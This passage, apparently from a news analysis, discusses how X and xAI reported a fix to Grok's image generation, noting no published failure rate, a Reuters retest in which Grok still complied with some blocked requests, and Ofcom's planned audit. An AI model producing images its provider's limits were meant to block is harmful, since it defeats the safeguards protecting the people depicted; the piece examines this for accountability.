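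A useful public notice about a fix would include when the failure began, which routes it affected, how many pictures the provider removed, and how often the same requests succeeded before and after the fix. X published a description of its new limits, and xAI had published Grok's instructions, which let critics examine them. Neither seems to have published a failure rate. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether Grok complied less often in the second Reuters test because of a repair or by chance.

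Regulators enforcing the EU's new duty to correct misuse will need such figures too. Ofcom planned its own audit of X and Grok for February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled. Its October update doesn't include the audit's findings.
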